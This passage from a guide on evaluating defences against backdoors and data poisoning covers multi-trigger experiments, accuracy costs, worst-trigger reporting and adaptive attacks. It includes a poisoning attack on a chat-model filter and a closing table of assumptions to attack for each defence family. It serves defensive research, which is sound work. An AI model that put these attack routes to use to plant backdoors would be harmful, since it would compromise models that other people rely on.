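1. Write down what the defender has: the data, the training run, the finished model or only its outputs, plus the number of trusted clean examples. Give every defence in the comparison the same clean examples and the same effort at tuning.
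2. Choose the settings on one dataset and freeze them before testing on any other.
3. Train models on unpoisoned data, and models with each trigger alone.
4. Train models with several triggers, changing one factor at a time.
5. Repeat every run with different random seeds, with and without the defence.

For the second step, the US intelligence research agency IARPA hid the test models from the teams building detectors. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the teams submitted their software to a server that ran it without internet access. The organisers trained 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with backdoors, and put up to four triggers in one model. Many false alarms came from models that were bad at recognising some class, so a test of a detector should include mediocre clean models as well as good ones.

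The fourth step has four factors. The settings below would suit CIFAR-10.

| Factor | Starting point | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Number of triggers | Ten, of different kinds | One, three |
| Target labels | One random target per trigger | One shared target, all-to-all |
| Images per trigger | 500 | 50 |
| Shared examples | Each image carries one trigger | Several triggers in the same image |

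Testing every combination would take up to 36 settings. Changing one factor at a time takes seven, though it can miss problems that appear only when two factors change together.

Alex and colleagues did not test BaDLoss against several triggers in the same example, because they expected a model to learn such a combination quickly and BaDLoss to detect it. That is plausible, but BaDLoss might miss the combination if the model learned it at the same pace as clean images.

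Adding triggers also adds poison unless the number of images per trigger falls, so each trigger needs two controls in which it is the only trigger. If the mixture has ten triggers with 500 poisoned images each, one control would use 500 images, to match that trigger's share of the mixture, and the other would use 5,000, to match the total amount of poison. If a defence copes with 5,000 images of one trigger but not with the mixture, the amount of poison can't explain the failure.

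### Telling interaction from plain failure

The results of Alex and colleagues show why a reviewer needs attack success rates for the triggers alone and together, each with and without the defence. The table gives these rates in percent.

| Trigger | Defence and dataset | Alone, undefended | Alone, defended | Together, undefended | Together, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimple pattern | Spectral Signatures, CIFAR-10 | 99.88 | 1.87 | 96.74 | 99.80 |
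| Checkerboard patch | Spectral Signatures, CIFAR-10 | 92.93 | 88.62 | 91.58 | 91.50 |
| Single pixel | Spectral Signatures, GTSRB | 1.00 | 0.80 | 93.11 | 91.14 |
| Stripes | BaDLoss, GTSRB | 56.95 | 60.70 | 49.36 | 1.75 |

The defence removed the dimple pattern when it was the only trigger but did nothing against it in the mixture, so that failure comes from interaction between triggers. The defence hardly affected the checkerboard patch, whether alone or in the mixture, so interaction does not explain that failure.

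The single-pixel trigger didn't work alone even without a defence, so its 0.80% success rate against Spectral Signatures doesn't show that the defence worked. Adding the other triggers raised that rate to 91.14% by strengthening the attack, not by breaking the defence. With the stripes, the interaction between triggers helped the defender.

### The cost when there is no attack

Most of the models or datasets a defender checks will probably be clean, and a defence may reduce accuracy on those too. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measured this loss by pairing each backdoored CIFAR-10 model with one that had the same training recipe and random seed but no working backdoor. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the comparison models' training data usually contained ten poisoned images, too few to create a backdoor.

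Over eleven seeds, fine-tuning lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, Neural Attention Distillation by 0.33, fine-pruning by 1.05, Neural Cleanse by 1.31 and Adversarial Neuron Pruning by 2.49. SAU and I-BAU, which unlearn adversarial changes, lowered it by 2.70 and 5.70 points. Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered it by 33.2 points, probably because it always unlearns some examples and almost all the available ones were clean. On backdoored models, SAU appeared to lower accuracy by only 1.39 points, about half the drop on the twins.

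Xu and colleagues also found a fault in BackdoorBench. For three attacks, including WaNet, the benchmark schedules the first reduction in the learning rate for epoch 100, when training ends. The models therefore start out less accurate than they should be, and fine-tuning raises their accuracy, so the repair appears not to reduce accuracy. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule for WaNet's twins, the average change in accuracy from three repair methods went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. Two of the 48 defence papers they read in full relied on the affected models to claim that a defence did not reduce accuracy. The fault matters less for ranking defences against the same attack, since they all start from the same model.

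Even with a correct baseline, average clean accuracy can hide a large loss in a single class. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the largest accuracy drop in any one class. On a CIFAR-100 model with a patch backdoor, Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced overall accuracy by 1.91 points but accuracy on the target class by 52 points. A newer repair method, D3, cut another attack's success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 25 points.

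Checking only the target class would miss much of this damage. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair that Song and colleagues report, the target was never the class that lost the most accuracy. A reviewer should look at every class and report the rarest ones separately, because BaDLoss discarded about half of the clean images in GTSRB's rarest classes. On CIFAR-100, some of the largest drop will be due to chance, because each class has only 100 test images and the largest drop is picked from 100 classes. Repeating the measurement on the unpoisoned twin would show how much.

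### Reporting the worst trigger

With BaDLoss, mean attack success on CIFAR-10 was 7.98%, but a stripe trigger still worked 33.52% of the time. On Imagenette, the mean was 19.17%, but a stripe trigger worked 53.18% of the time, barely less than the 56.51% without the defence.

Because an attacker needs only one working trigger, the most important number is the success rate of the most effective trigger. Using this number can change the ranking of defences. The table shows Alex and colleagues' results for attack success, in percent, on Imagenette with all five attacks present.

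| Defence | Mean | Worst trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BaDLoss | 19.17 | 53.18 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 24.68 | 49.72 |
| Causal Backdoor Defense | 25.50 | 98.33 |
| Spectral Signatures | 30.62 | 54.91 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 32.77 | 78.39 |

Cognitive Distillation and Causal Backdoor Defense have almost the same mean attack success rate, but Causal Backdoor Defense left one trigger working nearly every time. The mean would still be useful if five attackers had each planted one trigger, because it would show how well they did on average.

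An attacker who can choose a trigger for each input may succeed more often than the most successful single trigger does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences against inputs altered to fool an ordinary model, recommends scoring a defence against the best attack on each input. If three triggers with the same target each worked on a different 30% of inputs, the most successful trigger would score 30%, but the attacker could succeed on 90%. For BaDLoss on CIFAR-10, the share of images on which at least one trigger works must be between about 34% and 56%, the sum of the seven triggers' success rates. Evaluators can find the exact figure by saving each trigger's result on each image.

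The worst trigger can also differ from run to run. Suppose each of five triggers always works in a different one of five runs and never works in the other four. Each trigger then has an average success rate of 20%, although every run left the attacker a trigger that always works. A reviewer should take the highest attack success rate among the triggers in each run, then report the average and range of those rates. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times and found that clean accuracy was stable for most defences, while attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

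### How many triggered inputs to test

Even if no triggered input succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the 95% upper bound:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 tests and no successes, a reviewer can report a success rate under 1% for that trigger. One success would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

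Testing ten triggers requires a correction. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the ten is too low could be as high as 50%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the reviewer allows each trigger only 0.5%. For $m$ triggers, the bound on each becomes approximately

$$\frac{\ln(m/0.05)}{n},$$

which is about $5.3/n$ for ten. The next table assumes that no test succeeds.

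| Tests per trigger | Bound for a single trigger | Bound for each of ten triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 16.2% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.75% |
| 530 | 0.56% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.18% |

Supporting the claim that each of the ten triggers succeeds less than 1% of the time takes about 5,300 tests in total. With only 300 tests divided among them, each trigger could still have a success rate of up to 16%.

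The calculation covers only the model and triggers in the test. A defence that retrains the model may do worse on another run, and ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The calculation also doesn't suit tasks where clean models often give the attacker's label by mistake, as the film-review classifiers did on about 20% of inputs. For those tasks, the reviewer has to compare the repaired model with a clean one, and with 300 inputs for each, a difference of less than about six percentage points could be due to chance.

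### What makes an adaptive test fair

The 2018 study defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified and limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends settling the threat model first and then trying everything it permits. It treats a defence's success against attackers who don't know the defence as necessary but not sufficient. Many tests still use only such attackers, including academic tests of defences against malicious instructions hidden in a language model's input, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

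The attacker in the test should know the method and its settings, but the defender may keep a secret key if it is easy to change. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a filter that checks how an input affects a chat model's refusal of a harmful request (the probe). When the attacker knew the exact probe and prepared the poisoned data for it, the filter's AUROC fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper calls this attack unrealistic because the defender can hide the probe and change it at random. That is a fair reply if the filter also withstands an attacker who knows how the defender picks probes and prepares for many of them.

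An adaptive attack should target the assumption on which the defence depends. For example, the defence in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) examines each training example with both the suspect model and a separate CLIP model, so the paper tests two attacks, one meant to mislead each model. An attack on both at once would be a natural next test.

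The test should state the attacker's budget: how many examples they can alter, how many triggers they can plant, what clean data they have and how many models they can train while preparing. When Zhu and colleagues tested the decoy branch, they gave the attacker the full clean dataset and the network's architecture but no control over training after releasing the poisoned data. The budget should also count samples used as camouflage. The CLIP-guided paper set a poisoning rate of 5%, but one of its attacks used an additional 50% of the samples as camouflage.

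Alex and colleagues dismiss attacks that imitate clean loss trajectories as impractical, which is a claim about the attacker's budget. A reviewer could test this claim by allowing the attacker a fixed number of training runs, such as 100.

**Control.** The same poisoned data must create a working backdoor in a new, undefended model. Otherwise the attack may have failed by itself.

Even a careful adaptive test can miss a successful attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can automate such tests. They studied defences against adversarial examples, but the same is probably true of backdoor defences. A standard set of attacks is a useful minimum, and somebody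 other than the designer should then try to break the defence. If the designer changes the defence in response, the adaptive test has to start again.

With several triggers, the attacker can also choose when to use each one. *NNoculation* (2020) tests a defence that retrains a face-recognition model after catching triggered inputs. The attacker first used lipstick and eyebrows as triggers, and held back a third, sunglasses, until the model had been retrained once. Each round of retraining reduced the success of the triggers then in use to zero. For a defence of this kind, a reviewer should also count how many triggered inputs succeed before each round, because the attacker may need only one.

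### A checklist by family of defence

For each defence in use, a test should include at least the condition in the last column. If a developer combines several defences, the attacker in the test should face them all at once.

| Defence | Assumption to attack | Condition the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and limits on sources | The indexed files were clean, and no attacker controls many sources | Poison present before indexing, spread over many sources |
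| Clustering and spectral audits | Poisoned examples in a class form one group or lie in one direction | Several triggers in one class, with unequal strengths |
| Density audits | Poisoned examples have few close neighbours | High rates per trigger, and several targets |
| Libraries of known triggers | The library covers the attacker's trigger | Kinds of trigger outside the library |
| Review by a language model | Each poisoned example looks wrong by itself | Poisoned examples with correct labels |
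| Loss monitoring | Models learn poisoned examples at an unusual pace | Triggers learned at the pace of clean data, mixed with faster and slower ones |
| Decoys and shallow experts | A small component learns every trigger first | Triggers of different complexity, and all-to-all labels |
| Scanners that compare classes | Most classes are clean | Backdoors to at least half of the classes |
| Trigger reconstruction and extraction | The search can represent the trigger, or the model repeats it | Triggers that vary with the input or depend on meaning |
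| Pruning | A few identifiable neurons carry the backdoor | Several targets, and further fine-tuning after the repair |
| Removal through a known or dummy backdoor | Unknown backdoors use similar internal features | Unknown backdoors with different behaviours |
| Input filters | One part of the input controls the answer | Two triggers in one input, and triggers spread over the whole input |
| Voting with a certificate | The attacker stays within the certified number of changes | A realistic count of altered examples, including any in pretraining data |
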